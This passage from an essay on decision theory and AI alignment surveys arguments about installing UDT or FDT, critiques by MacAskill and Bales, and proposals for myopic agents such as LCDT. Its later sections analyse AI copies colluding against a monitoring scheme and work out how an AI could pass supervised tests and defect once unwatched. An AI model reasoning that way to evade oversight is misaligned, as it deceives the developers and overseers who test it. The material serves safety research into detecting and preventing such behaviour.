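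The most ambitious practical claim is that developers should install a particular decision theory. This fits best with what Rice and Manheim call the case for *precise specification*, that researchers need a theory exact enough to build at least one AI from the ground up. They distinguish this from the case for *prediction*, which requires a theory that researchers can use to forecast roughly what every advanced AI will do, including any that somebody else built by methods nobody understands.

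Neither UDT nor FDT is ready to be built into an AI agent. FDT has no general account of what would follow if a function gave a different output, and UDT needs a prior that nobody knows how to write down. Both are also of limited use for prediction, because a theory of how an ideal agent decides doesn't show how far a given AI will fall short of that ideal. Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, do study what makes beliefs and decisions reasonable, partly to understand how powerful AI systems might behave. But they reject the common view that one can simply choose whichever decision theory gets the most utility.

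The second claim is that studying these cases clears up confusion about what good reasoning is. Bensinger gave this as the reason for MIRI's work, and said the aim was not to make AI systems follow a decision theory. In his view, developers who don't understand what it means to reason about the results of acting differently would be "flying blind" when they designed, inspected or repaired a system that reasons this way. He made a similar point about probability. An advanced AI's code may look nothing like a probability textbook, but its developers are still building something that has to reason about uncertain events, and it helps to know what doing that well involves.

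Bensinger also passed on a more specific version of the argument. One can think of building an AI as a search for actions that make the world go well. The search requires a function that takes an action and returns how good the world would be "if the AI takes that action". CDT, EDT and FDT interpret the "if" differently, so anyone who sets up the search has to choose an interpretation, knowingly or not.

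This second claim doesn't depend on whether an AI should pay Omega. If research on counterfactual mugging ended with a convincing argument for refusing, it would have cleared up just as much confusion. But it is hard to show that less confusion leads to safer systems. According to Rice and Manheim, supporters compare working without this understanding to building a Moon rocket before calculus existed. Calculus gave engineers exact answers, though, and a loose theory of agency might not do the same for AI. Rice and Manheim also point out that an argument becomes weaker with every assumption it needs. If a safeguard depends on three steps from the theory to a working system, and each step independently has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 34%.

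Wei Dai's reasons for doing decision theory research lead to a third claim, that an AI must be able to find and fix flaws in its own decision-making. His reasons include understanding how flawed decision procedures could make AI systems fail, learning about the nature of rationality and philosophy, and making progress on puzzles such as free will. Rice and Manheim cite Dai as an example of someone who argues that the research is useful without ranking it above other work.

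Dai isn't optimistic that people will solve decision theory in the foreseeable future. Any theory they devise might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, for instance in how it bargains or how quickly it makes commitments. He would therefore rather have a superhuman AI work on improving its decision theory than carry out the one it started with.

One reader objected that if people can't verify that an AI is free of such flaws, they can't trust it to remove them. Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in decision-making, and that any definition might itself be flawed, so people could search for years without being sure they had found everything. He compared the task to factoring a very large number, which is easier to do by looking for a good algorithm than by working by hand. He also guessed that an AI could start with a rough grasp of how to do philosophy and still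 arrive at the right answers, whereas one that started with a roughly right decision theory might not. As evidence, he said that humans don't seem to use a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one, but may well have a way of doing philosophy that would.

Son-of-CDT shows why Dai's requirement is so demanding. The CDT agent in the retro blackmail case rejects the patch that would save it because it also uses CDT to judge patches. To fix itself, an AI would have to be able to question the standard it uses to judge changes to itself. That is a kind of philosophical ability, which is hard to train because the people training it disagree about the answers.

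### Reasons to think it matters less

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill concludes that the messy collection of shortcuts he expects to work best for an AI would also depend heavily on particular facts about the world and on how much computing power the AI has. In the first example, whether the AI seller should hold out for $80 depends on facts that no decision theory supplies: how many buyers can run a copy of it, how many other sellers they could go to, and how often it will lose a sale by misjudging someone.

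Demski, who defended UDT in the comments, granted that it is hard to apply to realistic situations. His defence covered single-player games, but not games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics. An AI that bargains with other AIs faces both. MacAskill therefore has the better case about what a developer should build today. Still, an AI that follows a messy collection of rules will either pay Omega or refuse, and a developer who cares which it does needs a view on which is better.

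Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when he wrote the paper, questions whether advanced AI systems will resemble these formal models. He considers a popular argument that they will. An agent whose preferences break certain rules, for instance by being circular, will accept trades that are certain to leave it worse off. Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and competent systems won't accept such trades. The argument concludes that advanced AI systems will obey the rules and therefore, by a mathematical theorem, behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

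Bales rejects each step. One of the rules, which concerns how an agent weighs very small probabilities, isn't supported by this kind of argument, because an agent that breaks it isn't guaranteed to lose. He also doubts that competition removes such weaknesses. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive fierce commercial competition. And even if an AI did maximise expected utility, we couldn't predict what it would do without also knowing its goals, because even odd behaviour can fit some set of goals. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back could have wanted each thing at the time they got it.

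He sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT, so his paper isn't about Omega. But CDT, EDT and UDT are all rules for maximising expected utility, and they differ over how to calculate it. If a capable AI needn't come close to maximising expected utility, it needn't come close to following any of them.

His reasoning about costs also applies here. Immunity to exploitation has no benefit if the exploitation never happens, and to exploit a weakness, someone has to know about it, want to use it and have the means to do so. Suppose it would cost a developer $1 million to train an AI to pay reliably. At Nesov's stakes and with a perfect predictor, the AI would have to take part in about 200 of Omega's games before the training paid for itself, and no one has yet played one. The developer might do better to spend the money on making the AI harder to deceive, because an AI that never gives in to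 blackmail can still be tricked into paying a forged invoice.

Bales concedes in a note that he hasn't explored whether AI systems would exploit each other differently than humans do, and that an adversary with an AI's source code might change the balance. This is a large concession because the case that these dilemmas matter rests mainly on such access. How much the balance changes depends on how many people can run the AI and what they want from it. A company can keep a model's code secret, but customers who can question the model as often as they like may learn nearly as much about how it bargains.

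Other researchers think alignment is a machine learning problem, which nobody will solve by working on abstract decision theory without studying real systems. The two approaches differ partly for historical reasons. Paul Christiano explained in 2019 that MIRI's researchers thought some kinds of AI were hard to align, so they wanted to learn how to build a different kind, whose beliefs and reasoning people could understand. Developers have instead built their leading systems by training neural networks that are hard to interpret, and they can't directly program these networks to follow UDT.

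This is a good objection to installing a theory, but a weaker one to the whole subject, because training affects how a model decides and what it says about deciding, as the experiment with Kimi found. Whether a reward scheme teaches models to cooperate with their copies is a question about both machine learning and decision theory. Some developers already measure what a model favours after training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, but a developer could publish that measurement without ever having decided what the model ought to favour.

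### Why some researchers want the opposite disposition

An AI with harmful goals would not become safer by following a better decision theory, and it might become more dangerous. Suppose a developer has two copies of an AI check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's misconduct. The copies then face a prisoner's dilemma in which the developer wants them to defect. Two CDT agents report each other, while two EDT or updateless agents keep quiet.

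Paying Omega and protecting a copy are separate dispositions, so training an AI to refuse Omega's request doesn't by itself prevent it from colluding. Attempts to build *myopic* AI systems reveal another way in which an updateless AI is harder to oversee. A myopic system does whatever is best at the present step and doesn't plan for later ones. Some researchers hope such a system would be less likely to deceive people, since deception usually involves giving something up now to gain an advantage later.

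Reasoning about copies can undo this. *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu, discusses an agent that cares only about the present step and has a button that takes 10 points from whoever acts at the next step. Suppose that pressing it also gives the agent 1 point immediately, which would normally be reason enough to press. But if the agent assumes that the agent at the previous step reasoned exactly as it does, then pressing implies that it has just lost 10 points, so not pressing looks 9 points better. The agent ends up acting as if it cared about the future. An EDT agent will press if it can see that the previous agent didn't, but an updateless agent still won't, for the same reason that it takes one box when it can see that both are full.

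*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) proposes a theory designed to prevent this. An agent following LCDT ("lonely CDT") works out the effects of its acts as a CDT agent would, except that it treats other agents' decisions, and its own later decisions, as independent of its current act. It can still predict what other agents will do, but it chooses as if it couldn't influence them.

One of the test cases in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* is a simple model of an AI that behaves well until nobody is watching. The AI faces a series of choices and can't tell which of them it is facing. Take a version with one supervised choice followed by ten unsupervised ones. Defecting on the supervised choice earns 1 point and ends the game, because the overseer catches it. Defecting on an unsupervised choice earns 4 points and also ends the game. Cooperating leads to the next choice, and cooperating every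 time earns nothing. If the AI cooperates with probability *c* at each choice, it expects

(1 − *c*) + *c* × 4 × (1 − *c*¹⁰)

The AI's expected score is highest, at about 3.1 points, when *c* is about 0.76, compared with 1 point for always defecting. An AI that picks the best policy in advance will therefore pass the supervised test about three times in four and defect later. An LCDT agent believes that nothing it does will affect the overseer or its own later choices, so it has no reason to wait. It defects immediately, and the developer finds out during testing that something is wrong.

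Ordinary CDT doesn't give this protection. A CDT agent plans ahead, deceives people when that has good effects, and rewrites itself if it expects to gain. An LCDT agent sees no benefit in changing its own code, because it thinks its later decisions don't depend on what it does now. For the same reason, it wouldn't turn itself into a payer before Omega's toss, even if Omega were about to read its code. It gives up the $4,950 that a CDT agent would expect to gain from that change, but a developer who wants an AI that is easy to oversee may accept that loss.

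LCDT's other drawbacks are more serious. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, since it assumes that its request won't affect what the person does. One reader objected that it couldn't carry out plans with several steps either, because such plans rely on influencing its own later choices. LCDT also protects people from manipulation only if the AI's model of the world marks them as agents. If the model represents a person as a complicated mechanism with no agent in it, the AI is free to manipulate that person. The proposal deals with the loss of ability by using LCDT for systems that imitate human reasoning, which don't need to influence anybody to do their job. That would rule it out for an AI that negotiates, manages a project or works alongside other agents, and those are the systems most likely to meet someone who has read their code.
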